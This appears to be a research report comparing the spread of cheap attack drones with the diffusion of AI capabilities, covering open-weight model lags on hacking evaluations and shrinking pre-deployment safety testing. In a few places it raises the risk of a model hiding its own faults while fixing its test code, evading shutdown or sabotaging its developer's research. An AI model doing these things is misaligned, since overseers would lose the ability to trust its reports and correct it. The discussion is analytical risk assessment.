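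The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli use the French failure to argue that other countries were not catching up. Their article *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) disputes the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. In a shorter version published in The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), they compare counting a country's drones to counting its trains without asking how much railway it has. Drones need satellites, command centres and trained crews, so they predicted that only the richest and most advanced countries would have drones that could change the balance of military power. They thought insurgents would do better with mortars and car bombs. Turkey was among their examples of countries that had fallen short, because it had not yet built its own version of the 20-year-old Predator.

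In 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2 drones against Armenia in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. It also had 240 Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Armenia lost about a third of its tanks, and many commentators declared a revolution in warfare.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, which also covers Libya and Syria. Both Gillis co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work. Azerbaijan was already the stronger side, and Turkey sent it electronic warfare units, skilled operators and, by some accounts, the commanders who oversaw the drone campaign. In the most important battle, at Shusha, fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers reached the city on foot and fought at close range. Calcara and colleagues conclude that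 drones are effective when skilled people use them together with aircraft, artillery and radar, and that drones alone cannot make a weak army equal to a strong one.

Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, took a more nuanced view in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016). He and his co-authors predicted that drones would rarely win wars between states, because air defences can shoot them down, but that governments would keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents. According to its abstract, the article covers six settings separately, including deterrence and terrorism by non-state groups.

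These scholars were thinking mainly of large drones that return after a mission. Calcara and colleagues studied only drones above 600 kilograms. The drones that now matter most in Ukraine are far lighter, and most of them do not return.

### Iran's design, Russia's factory

Iran developed the Shahed-136, a slow propeller drone that flies hundreds of miles to a fixed target and explodes. Houthi insurgents were the first to use this type of drone, against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Russia received its first Shaheds in August 2022. Within about three months it had agreed to pay Iran $1.75 billion for the right to produce them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Russia calls its version the Geran.

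Russia planned to make 6,000 drones by September 2025. It expected each one to cost $48,000, a quarter of the purchase price, which implies that Iran was charging about $192,000. Upgrades had raised the production cost to around $80,000 by April 2024, but Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that Russia still made more than 10,000 drones in 2024 alone. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, published in March 2026, cites a rate of over 5,500 a month. By October, Alabuga could make more than 3,000 petrol-engined drones and more than 3,500 jet-powered ones a month, according to the Ukrainian outlet BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі*.

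The United States then copied the Shahed too. In July 2025, the Arizona company SpektreWorks presented LUCAS, which is probably an armed version of a target drone the company had built to imitate the Shahed, according to Parsch (2025) in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran (Simkins 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). A military spokesman put the price at roughly $35,000, according to NextGenDefense, but DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'* gives a range of $10,000 to $55,000 for the whole LUCAS family.

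The United States, which has the most advanced drones, copied a cheap one from Iran, a country under heavy sanctions. It is now trying to produce the copy, called LUCAS, in quantity. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) describes a $9 million contract to test whether robots can build the drones at remote locations.

### Ukraine's small drones

Early in the war between Russia and Ukraine, soldiers on both sides used civilian quadcopters, many of them from the Chinese company DJI, to find targets and drop grenades. Ukraine then turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which developed from the small drones that hobbyists race. They carry an explosive charge and send video to the pilot's goggles until they hit something.

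In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Current figures are in the millions but differ. A defence official said four million a year in June 2026 (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*), and President Zelensky said ten million in July (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). They may have been counting different things, such as purchases and capacity. The latest estimate is eight to nine million FPV drones in 2026 (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Ukraine also makes about 300 long-range drones a day and wants to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi, 2026, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*).

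| Drone | Maker | Output | Cost of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol-engined Geran | Russia (Alabuga) | Over 3,000 a month (October 2026) | About $80,000 (April 2024) |
| Jet-powered Geran | Russia (Alabuga) | Over 3,500 a month (October 2026) | – |
| LUCAS | United States | Undisclosed | About $35,000 (2026) |
| Long-range drones of all types | Ukraine | About 9,000 a month (August 2026) | – |
| FPV drones | Ukraine | 8–9 million a year (2026) | About $400 for one model (July 2026) |

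The last price comes from *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026). At those prices, Ukraine could lose 47,000 drones for every such helicopter it destroyed and still spend less than Russia lost. Drones that miss don't make headlines, so the example shows what is possible rather than typical.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until 2024, argues that drones have revolutionised war. They cause two-thirds of Russian losses at the front and have replaced artillery as the main striking force, according to a summary in The Odessa Journal's *NATO has missed the drone revolution*. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, puts their share of battlefield strikes at 95%, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Both men have reasons to promote drones, and successful drone strikes are easier to count than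 artillery hits because drones film them. Even if the true share of losses is well below two-thirds, it is far more than the sceptics expected.

### Which predictions held

Contrary to prediction, rich, advanced countries are not the only ones with drones that matter. Iran's design changed how Russia, a much stronger power, attacks cities. The Australian Army Research Centre counts three countries with armed drones in 2010, more than 40 in 2024 and 118 today, though the large jump since 2024 suggests that the last figure uses a looser definition.

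The sceptics were right that drones need a lot of support. An army has to train pilots, replace losses and find targets. Alabuga's drone complex has grown to as many as 116 buildings, and North Korea has reportedly sent up to 12,000 workers and engineers. Ukraine relies on richer allies, including Germany, which paid for 50,000 drones from the company that made the one that hit the helicopter.

They were also right that air defences can shoot drones down. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) reports that about 86% of Russia's Shaheds failed to get through up to May 2024. The rest did immense damage, especially to power supplies. Horowitz and colleagues inferred from this vulnerability that drones would not decide wars between states, and so far neither Russia nor Ukraine has won with them. But the vulnerability matters much less for a drone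 used as ammunition, like the Shahed, which isn't meant to return, than for an expensive, reusable one like the Reaper.

Some analysts still resist the word "revolution". The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* calls the change in Ukraine evolutionary, and RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* warns Western armies against giving up other weapons for drones. This fits Calcara and colleagues' view that drones work best alongside other weapons, but it doesn't support the earlier claim that simple drones hardly matter.

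### How a crude weapon stays useful

CSIS calls the Geran "a crude weapon" by most technical measures, but it can do more damage than a better drone because Russia can afford to lose most of the ones it launches. The cost of a successful attack depends on the share of drones that get through, which changes quickly. Ukraine intercepted 77% of Gerans in February 2024 and 97% in May. At $80,000 per drone, that raised Russia's cost for each one that got through from about $350,000 to $2.7 million, so the Geran would soon have stopped being a cheap way to attack if it had never changed.

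Commercial parts make changes easy. The Geran's engine copies a German design, and Russia can get it from Chinese factories. Its communications have used a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists, and modems from the Chinese company ZTE. According to BlackSeaNews, another Chinese company shipped satellite antennas to Russia as agricultural goods. Sanctions have done little to stop this trade. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, reports that 80% of the components in Iran's Shaheds are American and that Iran obtains them through shell companies and Chinese resellers. Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components* reports that Russia depends on China for at least 41 components. China could therefore slow production at Alabuga, much as the Netherlands has slowed China's chipmakers, but it has not done so.

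Soldiers and engineers then test the changes in combat. In November 2023, Ukrainian forces found a Geran with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. If the signal stopped before the drone reached its target, the Russians could infer that air defences were nearby and send the next drone around them. By June 2025 almost every Geran had a modem, and by the end of the year the modem was inside the body. Engineers also tried a Starlink satellite terminal, but it never became standard.

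Jamming produced a similar contest. An antenna array can cancel one fewer source of interference than it has elements, so four elements can defeat three jammers. Geran antennas had four elements in 2023 and as many as 16 by March 2025. Small changes can be very quick. CSIS describes the cycle between users and engineers as a matter of weeks, and a drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a receiver that workers had installed a week earlier. Putting a good change into thousands of drones takes longer, and the modem took over a year to go from a taped-on experiment to a standard part.

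A simple design also limits what engineers can add to it. When Ukraine began using interceptor drones, Russia fitted its drones with jet engines to escape them, but the old airframe wasn't strong enough for the higher speeds. Russia had to design new airframes and cut output while it changed its production lines.

Having many users also helps, because each discovers something others can copy. Iran and North Korea are learning from Russia's experience against Ukrainian air defences. *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* (Peterson, 2026) lists Myanmar, Colombia and Mexico among the places where tactics and technologies from the war have appeared.

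Defenders can also use large numbers of cheap drones. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and these accounted for 70% of the Shaheds it destroyed in January 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent.

### What carries over to AI

For misuse, the drone case supports the view that a good-enough system used by many people can be more dangerous than the best system used by a few. An open-weight model would spread even faster than the Shahed. Suppose ten attackers have the best AI model and succeed in half their attempts, while 10,000 have a weaker one and succeed in 1%. If each attacks once, the first group succeeds five times and the second a hundred times. Fraud and ordinary hacking resemble this example because attackers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails and can change their method and try again.

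The argument fails when the weaker system cannot do the task at all. If a model can't help anyone make a working pathogen, giving it to 10,000 people doesn't increase the risk of such an attack. That risk depends first on when any available model becomes capable enough, which the research frontier largely determines.

Most of the evidence also comes from armies with factories, trained pilots and foreign money. Peterson's list shows that irregular groups have adopted some of the methods, but not how much harm those groups have caused with them. A lone criminal with an AI model has less support than a Ukrainian drone unit, although the model may supply some of the missing skill.

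The drone case is mixed evidence on whether AI will concentrate power. Cheap drones gave Iran and Ukraine military options that only richer states once had, but Horowitz and colleagues warn about the use of drones against domestic opponents, which implies that drones can also strengthen a government against its own people. The case is almost irrelevant to harm that accumulates slowly, because attack drones are meant to do damage and the damage is obvious.

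The drone case can't show how likely loss of control is, or at which frontier it would begin. Gerans don't hide faults from their makers, try to avoid being switched off or design better Gerans. Engineers at Alabuga have to study wreckage and reports from the front, choose a change and build it. Rivals can do the same, which is one reason no side has kept a decisive lead. If AI development became self-reinforcing, rivals might be unable to keep up, however many weaker systems they had deployed.

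## How fast AI capabilities reach followers

Drone makers could copy a rival's change within months, while followers in the chip industry needed years. Researchers have measured this delay for AI by giving open-weight models the same tests as earlier closed models. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about eight, mostly because the studies used different tests.

### How to measure a lag

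A researcher who wants to know how far an open-weight model trails finds the earliest closed model with the same score and counts the months between the two releases. AISI did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai:

1. AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest suited an expert with ten years of it. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.
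2. It averaged the success rates and looked for closed models with a similar average. The closest were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out on 5 February 2026.
3. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, 131 days later, so its lag on these tasks was a little over four months.

AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which dates from 24 November 2025, so the lag on this test was just under seven months.

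Overall, AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. It also did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. AISI warns that these models have caught up only with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Followers may take longer to match those jumps.

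### One model, several lags

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. It put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and at four in May 2026. For hacking alone, it found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, after the release of GLM-5.3.

These figures seem to show the lag growing, while AISI's show it shrinking, but neither trend is certain. The October 2025 estimate had a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later estimate of four months. It also covered almost three years and averaged the lag across levels of ability, while the May estimate covered five months and averaged it across days. The last figure is for a different skill.

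The measured lag also depends on how "catching up" is defined. In May, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Averaging over days also gives a longer lag than AISI's method does, because the lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and can then grow by a day each day until a better one replaces it.

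Estimates of how far followers lag depend most on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April. The model matched American models about two months older on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own set, which includes private tests, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI chose its set in advance, so it didn't pick tests to make the model look bad.

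DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by more on a private programming test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, but this is harder to do with problems they have never seen. The newsletter Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind, but it considers their models strong.

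CAISI puts all its results on one scale by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI publishes ability in points, and a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5, which came out a day before DeepSeek's model, has 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

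Some tests have become too easy to reveal any lag. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview scored 95%. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gives an estimate at the short end of the range. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. The table compares the results for two models.

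| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own claims | About 2 months | 3 weeks to 2 months (coding) |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Over 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | – | 4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | 8 months | 6 months |

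The longer lags are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, since real tasks are rarely on a public benchmark. But defenders lose more by preparing too late than too early, so they should plan for a lag of about four months. This is shorter than the 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated for two flaws in the Mythos case.

The table also gives little reason to think that hacking skills spread more slowly than other skills. Epoch AI found a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in hacking than overall.

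In hacking, the lag depends on the task. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

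Nobody could yet measure the lag for that last skill, because no open-weight model in the comparison had caught up. Epoch AI's October 2025 average covers only ability levels that open-weight models had already reached, so it may understate how far they lag.

### How long a leader stays ahead

Closed rivals catch up faster than open-weight models do. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

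A company can stay in first place for longer than any of its models, because it often beats its own leading model with another. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place on 12 September 2024 and lost it to OpenAI's o1, and the two models together kept the company in first place for 194 days. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI also led from June to November 2025, with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn.

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by half a point, while the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026 was eight points. If Epoch AI counted only clear differences, several leads would be somewhat longer. Even so, a company that wants to use its lead to improve safety, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*, has recently had months rather than years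 to do it.

### The internal-public gap

All of these lags start at the closed model's public release, so they leave out the time its developer used it internally before release. By Epoch AI's measure, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, or about 20 months after OpenAI began using GPT-4 internally.

The starting date matters even more for o1, OpenAI's first model that reasons at length before it answers. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview version and published better scores for the full model, which customers could not use until 5 December. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar reported scores, on 20 January 2025, 46 days after the full o1 became available and 130 days after OpenAI published its scores. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before publishing the scores, so DeepSeek's actual lag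 was longer than 130 days. For o3, the next model in the series, Epoch AI's records show almost four months between the announcement in December 2024 and the release in April 2025.

The evidence for 2026 is better because outsiders have tested internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. As of 19 May, METR found none significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models.

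A documented model may not be available, though. The public knew about Mythos Preview, for example, but could not use it. METR's finding makes a large secret lead unlikely that spring, but it doesn't show that customers had models as good as those the companies' own staff used. The finding may also be out of date, since METR did another assessment between August and October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

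In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, Model 2, in a report that also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it often trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. The company describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026) and says the improvement is smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

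Model 2 shows that a gap in time and a gap in capability can be very different. If Anthropic never releases it, P never comes and the gap in time never ends. But the gap in capability was modest in August, and it disappears once the public can use an equally capable model. Even if Model 2 stays unreleased, it may affect public models if Anthropic trains them on data that Model 2 generates.

Even developers are finding such gaps harder to measure. Anthropic says it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements. Outsiders who rely on similar tests could miss a large internal lead.

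### Why followers catch up so quickly

Followers need less computing power than the leader did. Epoch AI estimates that training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models score almost the same on its index, at 149.7 and 150.0. DeepSeek therefore reached GPT-5's level about eight and a half months later with roughly a seventh of the computation.

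Better algorithms probably explain only part of that saving. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as Stix and colleagues assume, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.2 in eight and a half months, which leaves a factor of about three unexplained. Efficiency may have improved faster than assumed, or the estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro may also do better on benchmarks than in real work, or DeepSeek may have learned from its rivals.

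Running a model of a given ability is getting cheaper too. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time, using the developers' advertised prices. In one pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. In another, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

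Closed-model developers are cutting prices too. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more, a much smaller difference than AISI found with Opus 4.5. Much of the saving therefore comes from waiting a few months, whichever country produces the cheaper model. The necessary hardware is also becoming more common. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year of their release.

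Followers also save money by not repeating the leader's failed experiments. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Companies now publish less, but rivals can still learn from a release that an approach works. After OpenAI released o1, competitors knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the cost. Staff take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers, and some start rival companies, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. Nobody has measured how many months followers save through publications, releases or staff moves.

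Distillation may explain why some skills spread faster than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so a developer copying Fable's answers would collect far fewer about exploits than about programming. That would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but poorly on the hardest hacking tasks.

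The explanation is plausible but unproven. Exploits may simply be harder to learn, and GLM-5.2 doesn't show the same pattern, since CAISI found it closer to the leaders in hacking than in overall capability. If the explanation is right, filtering a dangerous skill out of a public service delays rivals as well as stopping users, which lengthens the preparation window. A developer that keeps a model internal, as with Model 2, gives rivals no outputs to copy unless somebody steals them.

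### More followers, and a leader that keeps moving

Falling costs also help the leader. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. More people and companies can reach a given level of ability (the access effect). Everyone also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders still tend to reach new levels first.

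In an invented example, a model that can find serious flaws in banking software costs $90 million to train, and efficiency improves threefold a year. After two years, training such a model costs $10 million, and many more companies can afford it. But a leader that still spends $90 million can by then train a model that would have cost $810 million at the start. The first skill has spread widely, but the leader has moved on to new ones, so a short lag doesn't mean that the two frontiers are merging.

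Misuse depends largely on the access effect, because each fall in cost adds people who could attempt an attack. Pilz, Heim and Brown want leading developers to look for dangerous capabilities while few others have them, and governments to prepare for when many do. With lags of four to eight months, the best closed model is a fair guide to what anyone with suitable hardware will be able to run a year later, so the research frontier is a useful early warning for misuse.

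The performance effect matters more for loss of control, because a model capable of sabotaging its developer's research will probably appear first at a company that spends heavily. When lags are short, several other developers, perhaps with weaker precautions, face the same danger within a year.

Short lags also make it harder for one company to concentrate power, unless progress speeds up so much that even a few months' delay becomes a large handicap.

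Harm that accumulates slowly depends little on whether a follower takes four months or eight to catch up, because organisations adopt AI slowly either way. It depends more on price, since a model that costs pennies per task can go into products where an expensive one would never be profitable.

A lag shows when a capability becomes available, but not who will use it or what damage they will do. Kimi K3, for example, succeeded once on The Last Ones, and the two institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody gives it initial access. But their simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the result doesn't show whether any criminal has tried the same attack on a real company.

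## What speed of release does to safety testing

Since early 2024, a typical model has held first place on Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks, so developers have good reason to release each new model as soon as possible. Safety testing is one of the easier steps to shorten. The common conclusion that fast release is dangerous depends on three claims, each of which could be true without the next: that competition shortens testing, that shorter testing misses faults, and that the missed faults cause serious harm.

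### How long outside testers get

Companies seldom publish how long they test their own models. More information exists about outside testers, and *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects it. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the figures need some confirmation. Those for Opus 4.6 agree with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and tests. METR confirms that it received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before the release.

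The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. For comparison, the last column of the table converts each window into weekdays.

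| Model | Tester | Disclosed time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Not stated, but recruiting began 7 months before release | – |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 10–15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | About 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Under a week | 5 or fewer |
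| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | – |

None of the stated times reaches 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest. METR first received a version of the model exactly 20 weekdays before its release, but shared preliminary results after about three weeks.

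The table compares different testers doing different work, so it is weak evidence that testing has shrunk from months to days. METR had one week to test GPT-4.5, three for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days, then to three working days. The largest drop is between GPT-4 and the models since, but OpenAI never disclosed how long any of its experts had GPT-4.

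Developers also release models more often than they did in 2023, and a smaller change between models may need less testing. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a testing window of 20 business days would have taken up more than a third of that time. The European code lets a developer skip outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from increases too small to add risk. Opus 4.6 would probably not have qualified, because Anthropic saw signs of hacking abilities that its earlier models had lacked.

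The table has other weaknesses. It leaves out every model whose testers disclosed no dates, and those testing windows may have been longer or shorter than the ones listed. METR (2026), for example, published a detailed account of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol without saying how long they took. Testers also often get an early version of a model, which may differ from the released one. AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, though it later found that its results seemed to hold for the final model.

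Reported testing times are hard to compare because a "day" can mean a working day or a calendar day. OpenAI's 15 days for o3 and METR's three weeks may both be right, because three working weeks contain 15 working days. AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 must be calendar days, since eight working days from 13 November would have ended on launch day. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for scheming, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday, which a count of working days would leave out.

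The number of days is also a poor measure of how much work people did. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers, or about 12 hours each. Microsoft assigned more than 70 of its own experts to the model for several weeks, but it is not a disinterested tester because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

### What testers and companies say

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved in the process said testing lasted six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, and blamed OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times's sources also said that OpenAI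 had run its most thorough tests for biological misuse, which involve training a model further on specialised data, only on older and weaker models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also defended testing intermediate versions of its models, which it described as nearly identical to the final ones. The Financial Times reported that testers had "days", but that can't apply to every tester, because METR had about three weeks with o3. METR still complained that it had "only three weeks".

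An earlier case shows that safety testing can be rushed even when it starts months before launch. Outside testers began work on GPT-4o in early March 2024, more than two months before its launch on 13 May. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its own final safety tests into a single week. One employee told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

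By July 2026, some testers said that they too got days where they had once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arose because companies grant access voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." The article did not include a response from any company about testing time.

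OpenAI's contracts with external testers support Chan's point about dependence. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts that require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing work on unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews such work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. METR reports that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation didn't change any conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. A tester who wants access to the next model may therefore hesitate to complain about having too little time to test the current one.

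Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 discloses that staff short of time used the model to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model in that position could hide its own faults. Anthropic considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of coherent dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that teams under pressure might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

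A rival's behaviour can also affect precautions more directly. Days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully. The clause covers safeguards rather than the length of tests, but it shows that OpenAI expects competition to put pressure on its standards.

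Altogether, this is moderately good evidence that competition shortens testing. The complaints come from several organisations over two years, and Anthropic's admission goes against its own interest. But most of the witnesses are anonymous, and testers nearly always want more time. No study has compared how long companies test when a rival is close with how long they test when they are far ahead. Money also limits testing. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds tests, told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would need information about unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

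### Whether followers test less

If competition reduces testing, companies that are behind might test least. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared outside testing of eight developers' 2025 models. It used company documents and, for several developers, their own answers to a survey.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release |
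|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Not listed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups | 2–3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | 3–5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Not listed |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | – |

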